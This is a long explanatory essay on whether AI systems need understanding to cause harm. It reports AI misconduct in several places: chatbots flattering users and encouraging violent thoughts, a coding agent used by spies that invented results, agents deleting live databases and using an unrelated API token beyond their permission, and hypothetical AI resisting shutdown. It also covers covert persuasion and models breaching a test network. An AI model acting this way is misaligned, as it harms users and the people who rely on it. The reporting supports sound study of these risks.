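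### Saba's argument about plans

The AI researcher Walid Saba argues that language models are not the kind of thing that could endanger humanity. Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the website of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, addresses an imaginary aunt with ordinary common sense who has heard alarming things about GPT-4. He distinguishes being dangerous from merely being able to cause damage, as a hurricane or a knife can. To be dangerous, something must be able to decide on a harmful goal. His argument then runs as follows:

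1. To pursue a harmful goal *G*, a system must devise a plan with subgoals *g*₁, *g*₂, ..., *g*ₙ.
2. Before it moves on to *g*₂, it must know that it has achieved *g*₁.
3. To know this, it must be able to tell what is true now that was not true before.
4. A language model cannot tell what is true.
5. Therefore, a language model cannot be dangerous.

Saba gives two reasons for step 4. He says that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so "I know" doesn't even apply to them. He also says that they are statistical systems that take in text and cannot decide which parts are true.

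Häggström's reply refutes the point about mental states. To move on to *g*₂, a system only has to z-know that it has achieved *g*₁, which means having an internal state that changes when the subgoal succeeds and triggers the next step. A thermostat has a very simple version of this state, which turns off the heating when the room is warm enough.

The point about truth is more serious, because it concerns functional understanding. It is fairly convincing for the "passive" models Saba describes, which produce text and get no feedback on what happens next. An agent sometimes does get feedback. After trying to create a file, for example, it can list the folder's contents to check whether the file is there. Statistical training doesn't prevent a network from keeping track of facts either, since the Othello model kept a record of the board that guided its moves. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does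 ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Saba's blanket denial treats these as one question, but a model could have rich internal representations and little disposition to act.

Knight Capital's router couldn't detect when it had achieved its subgoal, so it kept trading. Saba could classify this as damage rather than danger. But he also tells his aunt that language models "can never be harmful" on their own, a claim his definitions don't support.

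The remaining part of his argument gives good reason to think that a system that loses track of its own progress will fail at long plans. Researchers can measure how badly AI agents lose track, and this may vary between models.

### Where consciousness would still matter

Searle's point still applies to blame. It makes sense to resent a person who hurts us out of malice, but not a falling rock. If computers have no real motives, no computer has ever wanted to hurt anyone, and being angry with one is a mistake. The blame belongs to whoever built it, gave it access or told it what to do. A company whose AI agent destroys a customer's records, for example, could not excuse itself by saying that the agent acted out of malice.

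Consciousness would also matter for how we should treat machines, and even for how bad some catastrophes would be. Häggström considers a future in which robots eliminate us and colonize the universe. Although it makes no difference to the people eliminated whether the robots are conscious, one might think somewhat better of the outcome if the robots can enjoy their lives than if they experience nothing and the universe is wasted.

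Searle's conclusion could still be right if some dangerous behaviour required consciousness. He told Almond that animals need consciousness to feed, fight, flee and reproduce, and that a machine that behaved like a person without it might be impossible in practice. MIRI concedes that an AI system might need something like human consciousness to match our ability to plan or to model other minds. The Chinese room cannot support this idea, because in it, by assumption, the man performs perfectly without understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose makes the kind of claim that is needed. As Almond explains, Penrose thinks that brains rely on physics no computer can reproduce, so a computer could not even produce the right behaviour.

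Unlike Searle's argument, a claim like this can be refuted by what computers do. Suppose someone says that deceiving an expert requires consciousness, and then a computer deceives an expert. Either the claim is false or the computer is conscious. Either way, we can no longer count on a lack of consciousness to protect us from that kind of deception.

### Machines that believe they are not conscious

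The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that a lack of consciousness could make AI safer, provided the AI knows it isn't conscious. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), he argues that a system with a justified belief that it is not conscious would have no selfish moral reason to resist being shut down or changed. It could not appeal to its own suffering or unjust treatment, or conclude that its welfare outweighed ours. Hoel worries that an AI system that believed it was conscious and accepted a moral theory such as utilitarianism might decide that replacing humanity was right. If its makers had trained it to do what is morally best, that decision would not be a malfunction.

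Hoel proposes building networks that fit as few theories of consciousness as possible, for example by making them more like the machine Ned Block imagined, an enormous table of inputs and outputs. Simply training a model to say that it isn't conscious might encourage deception. Hoel instead wants models to learn how engineers designed them and to be convinced by the case that they aren't conscious.

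If the proposal works, Searle's 2014 argument fails. A belief about consciousness can change a non-conscious machine's behaviour only if the machine can have states that work like beliefs, which Häggström calls z-beliefs. If some z-beliefs can make a machine safer, others can make it more dangerous. Grey and Segerie give the example of a completely unconscious system that can detect whether people are monitoring it and adapt its behaviour.

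A machine's belief that it is not conscious would also help only against dangers that arise from its concern for itself as a being that matters. A chess program protects its king without any view about the king's moral status, and a paperclip machine could protect its off switch in the same way. Hoel accepts that a non-conscious system might still resist shutdown for the sake of some greater good, that it might become too capable for our methods of control, and that people could misuse it. Hoel suggests measuring how the belief changes a model's behaviour, but has not yet demonstrated the effect. The paper also cites tests in which none of three popular families of models believed that it was conscious. If those results hold for more capable models, the models already have the belief, and any extra safety would have to come from giving them better reasons for it.

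## Whether persuading people takes understanding them

Persuading people seems to require understanding them. Psychologists call this kind of understanding theory of mind, the ability to track what another person believes and wants and to explain their behavior in those terms. It is a form of functional understanding, so it doesn't matter here whether a language model feels anything for its listener. If a model can change people's minds without a theory of mind, persuasion is a much more human example of the sufficiency claim than a virus or a trading program, at least for harm to individuals and for large-scale harm through human use.

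In the classic theory of mind test, Sally puts her marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking, and the person being tested has to predict where she will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that someone can answer correctly by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any beliefs to Sally. They call this associative theory of mind, because it only links cues to behavior. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behavior, and planning theory of mind uses that causal knowledge to change what someone thinks or does. For example, someone who wants a friend to go vegan would benefit from finding out whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the climate or spends hours cooking.

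### Where the persuasive effect comes from

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were only slightly more persuasive when they had information about the listener. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. In some conversations the model had the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age and party. This personalization added only 0.43 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. If persuasion depended on knowing the listener, the increase should have been much larger.

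The content of the model's messages mattered more. The model moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to give facts and evidence, and by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their experiences, which both depend on attention to the listener, did worse than the plain instruction. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions.

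The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system produced at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Like natural selection, the method can work without representing why a reply persuades. But the predictor also used the preceding conversation, so it may have learned something about listeners.

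*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The people included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

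The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over debaters who had trained against them disappeared. Patience doesn't explain the original lead, because conversations with the slowed models lasted just as many turns as before. Fluency probably doesn't either, since shorter messages from the same models should be just as fluent.

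The volume of claims therefore seems to explain most of the models' lead over people, but not all of their persuasiveness. When limited to human speed, they still did as well as some of the world's best debaters. The claims also had to be relevant, which takes functional understanding of the subject. But they didn't have to be true, because listeners were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims.

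These experiments don't rule out that the AI systems formed a model of the listener. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. That may be because the systems responded to what people told them, or because a conversation has room for more claims. To separate these explanations, researchers need a listener whose beliefs and wishes they control.

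### A listener who volunteers nothing

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a simple program, the "rational bot", to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects the same three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the bot is missing four. If asked, the bot truthfully reports its information and values, but it volunteers nothing. It always picks the proposal that best fits its values, given the information it has.

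Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the bot favors C. If the bot values safety and speed, the persuader can win by telling it that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the persuader adds that B increases both speed and public trust, which the bot also values, the bot chooses B. In every game two facts are needed, two would spoil the result and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

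*P(n)* = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then hitting both useful ones. A random persuader can do no better than 7.5%, at six facts.

In the 2025 study, 124 people played against the bot, as did OpenAI's model o1-preview. When the bot's knowledge and values were shown on the screen, the model won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When this information was hidden, people did 11 points better than the model, which rarely asked all the necessary questions.

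The 2026 study repeated the game with a newer OpenAI model, o3, and then replaced the bot with people. Some played a role with assigned values, and others chose according to their own. The table shows how often the persuader won.

| Listener | Listener's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
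| Person playing a role | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 54% | 94% |

With hidden information, o3 did no better than chance against the rational bot but persuaded about half of the human role-players. It still asked the humans few questions, averaging 0.4 per game while disclosing 4.4 facts, whereas human persuaders asked 1.6 questions and disclosed 1.9 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3's messages to humans would have persuaded the rational bot only 2% of the time.

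People were easier to persuade partly because they said what they wanted without being asked. They could also go along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose, and they were open to arguments about what to value, such as o3's argument in one conversation that tight safety controls often hide problems. The role-players virtually never made a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same information, so they weren't simply being fooled.

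This is the most direct evidence that a system can persuade people without planning around their beliefs and desires. The samples were small, with the 94% coming from 18 games. o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when o3 could see the listener's knowledge and values. o3 dates from April 2025, and later models may ask more questions.

It's also unclear how much understanding o3 lacked. When the information was on the screen, both models were much better than people at working out which facts would change the bot's choice. That is functional understanding of how beliefs and values lead to decisions, at least in a simple game. When the researchers made o1-preview choose at each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 16 of 20 games with hidden information. It seems o1-preview could use information about a listener but usually didn't seek it.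 The experiments therefore support the sufficiency claim for persuasion without much understanding of the particular listener, but not for persuasion without any functional understanding.

### Delusions that nobody set out to encourage

A chatbot can also influence someone's beliefs when nobody intends it to. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using them. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample of 560 by hand.

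More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One user, who had come to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

People tend to like being told that they are right, so a chatbot trained partly on human ratings can learn to agree with them without planning to deceive anyone or representing what its agreement does to a particular person. If that person were becoming ill, a friend with reflective understanding would notice and stop agreeing. The chatbot's lack of understanding plausibly adds to the harm, as it did at Knight Capital, although a chatbot that recognized vulnerable people and wanted to exploit them would be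 worse.

How often this happens is much less certain. Many of the 19 people came from a support group for those harmed by chatbots, so their logs are weak evidence about ordinary users. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 first- and second-hand reports of harm. Delusions were present in 55% of them, the chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 32%, and only 6% mentioned earlier psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway.

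*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case that shows why this is difficult. A chatbot appeared to confirm a man's delusions and contradict medical advice, but a drug had already brought on his manic episode.

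### Counterfeit people and unnoticed adversaries

Late in life, Dennett called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes his reasons from an article in The Atlantic. He feared such systems would destroy trust, exploit our fears and talk us into policies that left us open to more manipulation. He wanted severe penalties for making them, and a hidden watermark like the one on banknotes, so that phones and computers could warn their owners.

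Dennett had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps us predict it. Some readers objected that this view was inconsistent with calling these machines counterfeit people. But a machine could have beliefs in this sense without being a person, and it could still be wrong to let it pose as one.

Nobody told the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study whether they were talking to a person or a machine, which is roughly the situation Dennett feared. But his remedy, a watermark, might not protect them much. The researchers note that in earlier work, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A watermark could still preserve trust between people, which was a large part of what Dennett wanted to protect.

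In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook has the opposite worry, that people may fail to notice they are dealing with an agent. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path. We recognize agents like the dog automatically, from cues such as having a body, moving on their own and behaving coherently over time. A video recommendation system has few of these cues, but it learns, adapts to each viewer and reliably pursues its goal.

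Crook calls one system adversarial to a second if it behaves as if maximizing a score that depends on the second acting against the second's own considered goals. A video recommender scored on viewing time, for example, may do best when someone who meant to go to bed watches five more videos. This supports Crook's argument only if the harm depends on the recommender's agent-like abilities and the viewer would have suffered less if they had recognized it as an agent. Crook admits that the last condition is the most contentious and that the evidence for it is only suggestive. The argument also fits chatbots less well than video recommenders, because a chatbot talks like a person.

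Even if Crook is wrong about recognition, the recommender is an example of harm without reflective understanding. It can't question its goal, and it doesn't need to represent the viewer's plans to undermine them. But it does need to predict well what the viewer will watch, so it isn't an example of harm without functional understanding.

### From changed opinions to large-scale harm

Most persuasion experiments pay people to have a conversation they might never have had otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot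 and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. Despite changes to the platform that encouraged talk about the economy, 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic. Those who did usually got only a brief mention, and people whose conversations offered more openings for persuasion were no more persuaded. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

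Even the effect of an open conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The models had also been more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, but a few months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

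Velez and colleagues note that even an effect this small could matter in a close election, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could try to produce it with a single change to its chatbot's instructions. The chatbot would not need to understand why the election mattered, because the company would supply the aim. But rivals could use the same technology, and outsiders could detect the change by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

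Average shifts in opinion are a poor measure of the risk of fraud, because a scammer needs only a few successes. A scammer whose chatbot contacts a million people can ignore everyone who doesn't respond, so volume can make up for a poor understanding of each victim. Volume helps much less when a system has to persuade one particular official who is suspicious, volunteers no information and will report a clumsy attempt. That official is more like the rational bot, against which o3 won 6% of its games, than like a paid volunteer in a survey. If a system acting on its own could cause a catastrophe only by persuading people like this, its failure to find out what they believed and wanted would be a serious obstacle until it learned to ask the right questions.

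## Whether finding and exploiting software flaws takes understanding

Someone who tries to break into a computer usually finds out at once whether the attempt worked, whereas a persuader seldom knows for certain whether it has changed someone's mind. A machine can automatically check whether an attempt gained access, much as it can check a formal mathematical proof. An attacker can therefore guess, test the guess and try again, without learning why the successful attempt worked. When testing is quick and takes few resources, it can replace a good deal of functional understanding.

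Programmers have long used this fact to find faults in their own work. In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was connected to an office computer over a phone line when a thunderstorm added random characters to what he typed. He was surprised by how many programs crashed, so he had students feed programs random characters on purpose. On each version of the Unix operating system they tried, this crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the standard programs. A generator of random characters has no understanding in any of the three senses. It exposes a fault by causing a crash, and a person then has to work out what went wrong and whether it matters.

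Repetition also did harm outside the laboratory that year. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. Any understanding involved was Morris's: he knew about the few flaws the worm exploited, and he programmed it to guess common passwords as well. By a rough estimate it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected. Morris apparently meant no damage. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but he had programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven, in case administrators faked the answer. Copies piled up until many machines were too slow to use. Like Knight's router, the worm kept no count of what it had already done, which made the harm worse.

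### How far retrying can go

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Guessing can cost less than expert work even when each guess is far less likely to succeed. Suppose one guess in a thousand works and each costs ten cents. Then 3,000 guesses cost $300 and give a 95% chance of at least one success. An expert who succeeds half the time needs five attempts to do about as well, and at $200 an attempt that comes to $1,000.

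Guessing stops working if the attacker can't check the steps along the way. Imagine a task with ten steps, where a guess at each step has one chance in ten of being right. If a machine can check each step separately, the guesser needs an average of ten attempts per step, or 100 in all. If it can check only the final result, all ten guesses must be right at once, which takes an average of ten billion attempts. Saba argued that a system must know it has achieved one subgoal before it moves on to the next. In much of computing, an automatic test can confirm this with almost no effort, which is one reason to be careful about generalizing from software to other long tasks.

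### The attack on HAWK

Designers of cryptography choose keys that are hopeless to guess, so cryptography is a good place to look for something more than guessing. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team developed it to resist attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

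Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. For a small version of the scheme, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use, so the discovery harmed no one. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on matters like keeping track of ideas.

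The attack runs from start to finish, so anyone can check whether it recovers a key. But someone has to come up with the idea before anyone can test it. Mythos, running as several agents at once, surveyed the published research, reasoned about the mathematics and ran experiments. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked.

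The cryptographer Matthew Green is impressed by this, but points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and instead applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Seeing that a known tool fits a structure where nobody had used it is still a fairly good example of grasping how parts connect, though a skeptic might conclude that Mythos was only recombining what it had read. Plenty of human research does little more than apply known tools in new places.

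Anthropic's second result was an attack on a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used almost everywhere. Mythos made the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster. Green finds this much less interesting than the HAWK result, because the attack would still take far more resources than anyone has. But it is better evidence about understanding in one respect, because Mythos could test parts of its idea by computer but couldn't try complete attacks until one succeeded. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right.

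The AES work also exposed weaknesses. At first the model wouldn't work on the problem because it had concluded that the existing attacks couldn't be improved. Later it tried to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher had to tell it to stay with the original one and look for something worth publishing. Its technical understanding was evidently better than its judgment of what it could achieve. Green compares working with such models to wading in a pond where the ground suddenly drops away, because a model is helpful up to a certain point and clueless beyond it, though that point keeps moving outward.

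### Explaining the results without understanding

A system with no functional understanding of cryptography probably couldn't have produced these attacks. It can't have remembered them, since they didn't exist before, and 60 hours is far too short for it to have tried nearly everything, as a population of bacteria does.

A better reply is that the trial and error happened earlier, when training adjusted the model over an enormous quantity of text and problems. The model may well have acquired its skill as blindly as the cuckoo did. But that explains where the skill came from, not what it consists of. Blind tuning could produce either a collection of reflexes or an internal model of how ciphers work, and reflexes are a poor explanation of success against a scheme that specialists had failed to break for two years.

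The HAWK and AES results are still only behavioral evidence, consisting of what Mythos produced and the reasoning it wrote down. In the Othello experiments, by contrast, researchers altered the model's internal record of the board, and its moves changed accordingly. The HAWK and AES results make functional understanding the most plausible explanation, but they don't identify the structure responsible. They also aren't evidence for or against conscious understanding.

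A more recent discovery matters more in practice but is harder to interpret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently found flaws in some cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

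HAWK was a proposal, whereas people rely on this cryptography now. Malicious people could use such a discovery to help cause large-scale harm, even if the model that made it did nothing more. But because the methods are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the models depended on insight, on large amounts of computation or on help from researchers. The statement is therefore weaker evidence about understanding than the HAWK attack.

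### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Most attacks on computers use mistakes in ordinary software rather than new mathematics. Finding a flaw is a separate skill from exploiting it, which means turning it into something an attacker can use. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both. The research organization Epoch AI checked this claim against the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

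Mythos Preview showed a clear jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered organizations up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so the increase may reflect extra spending. One startup claimed that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In the code of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

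This pattern fits the idea that repeated attempts help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Many copies of a weaker model can search different parts of a program at the same time, so money can make up for a lack of skill. Exploiting a flaw usually requires predicting fairly precisely how the program will behave, and more copies help less if none of them can do that. The two skills also support each other. Epoch AI notes that a model that can build a working exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which reduces the false alarms people have to deal with.

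A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives more direct evidence of what the best models do when nobody has deliberately planted a way in. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defenses, called Zero Energy. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the target in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

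A system can succeed reliably by guessing if it retries often enough, so the models' methods are better evidence of whether they understood the flaws than their reliability is. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's finding that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned across systems. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks. Unlike a random tester, these models used failures to decide what to try next, which requires some representation of why an attempt might have failed. The older model could also retry after a failure, but it made no progress.

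GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168, so this degree of understanding is already cheap. The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no people were defending the network, and the network was small. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. (In other tests in 2026, models got into the systems of real companies.)

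### An espionage campaign with invented results

A model can contribute to serious harm while being wrong about much of what it has done. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that they targeted about 30 organizations and that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The human attackers chose the targets, made the main decisions, and falsely told the model that it was carrying out defensive tests.

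According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. Some passwords it reported obtaining didn't work, and some information it presented as an important discovery was already public. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A small number of the intrusions still succeeded.

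The errors did little to protect the victims because many were easy to detect. A made-up password fails as soon as someone tries it, so the attacker loses only a few seconds. If the same model had invented an entry in a patient's medical record, the error might have gone unnoticed for years. In this campaign, the people and computers around the model made up for its poor grasp of its own results. The model had also been deceived about the purpose of the work, and it might have refused to continue if it had recognized the deception.

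Some critics of AI companies' claims accept that this sort of danger exists. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus doubts that Mythos is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He calls the question a red herring, because AI can cause harm without being generally intelligent.

A year after the espionage campaign, this way of working had spread. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November, and Martin (2026) summarizes its findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Since September, organizations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents, often with cheap, freely available models. None of the weaknesses was new, and a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents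 used. Compared with people working without them, the agents were faster, searched more exhaustively, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. The NCSC thought that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

These attacks support the sufficiency claim for harm through human use, and suggest that such harm requires fairly little functional understanding. They don't show the limit of what AI can do, because the attackers mostly weren't using the best models. A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

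Martin also reports that the agents were noisy, which made them easy to detect. The formula for repeated attempts ignores this cost. Suppose that each attempt on an organization succeeds with probability *p* and gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability *q*. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The chance of getting in before getting caught is then

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and one in a hundred gets the attacker caught, the attacker has only about a 9% chance of getting in before being caught. A criminal with 1,000 similar targets can still expect to get into about 90 of them if the organizations don't warn each other. An AI system acting on its own would be much worse off if a single discovery led people to switch it off everywhere. It would have to make each attempt more likely to succeed or less likely to attract attention, and either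 would require a better understanding of its target.

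## Accidental damage by agents that misread their situation

In a cyber attack, someone wants the damage, but agents also destroy data that the people they work for want to keep, often because the agents have misread their situation. A misreading is an agent's false assumption, not necessarily a conscious belief, about where it is, what its actions did or what it is allowed to do. Misreadings are gaps in functional understanding. The accidents described below all did local damage.

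Most accounts of these accidents come from the person who lost the data, often in a single social media post. Companies have publicly confirmed only some of them.

### Four kinds of misreading

An agent can misread its environment, typically by mistaking a live system for a test copy. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), retells a developer's Reddit post about an accident that July. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website and had connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, letting it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. One Prisma command compares two versions of that structure and can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from a stored list of changes. The agent gave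 Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared altogether because the list of changes was out of date. The site lost its users, their reviews and nearly 130 of its main entries. A few minutes later the agent stopped and told the developer what it had done. He restored most of the data from backups and copies left in other places. The agent may have issued the command because it confused the two databases, as Antipov describes it, or it may have correctly identified the live one but overlooked that Prisma empties a shadow database.

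An agent can also be wrong about the result of its last action. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works by typing commands, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which relies on Gupta's report, the command to create the folder failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked. If a folder doesn't exist, Windows can treat a command to move a file there as a command to rename the file. Each file then takes the folder's name and replaces the one before it. Only one of Gupta's files was left, and attempts to undo the damage failed.

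Gemini CLI failed in the way Saba describes, by moving on without knowing whether it had achieved its first subgoal. This mistake ruined the plan and also destroyed the files.

The agent at PocketOS misread both its environment and its permissions. It was Cursor, a programming agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent found login details that didn't match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it worked for everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent apparently assumed it was allowed to use the token because the token worked.

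It also had written rules. One told it never to run destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool that keeps track of versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so on a literal reading the rule did not cover what the agent did. Anyone who understood why the rule existed would have applied it to the volume immediately. (Another rule, in capital letters, told the agent not to guess, and it broke that one on any reading.)

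The deletion took nine seconds. By the time Crane wrote his account, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the rest. The two companies agree about the command but not about the safeguards. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating tokens made it too easy to end up with a broad one.

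Finally, an agent can misidentify its target. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (Ukrainian for "I broke something", 2026) reports that in September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The agent finished ten repair tasks. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that point to another place on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to.

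The agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted and the other 48,218 were live. This took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The only source for the story is a Reddit post that is no longer online, but its details are consistent, and following a junction by mistake is a well-known way to lose files. Similar reports include Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, from August 2026, in which an agent mistook a user's home directory (the folder that holds all of that person's files) for a temporary backup and deleted it.

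### Knowing when to check

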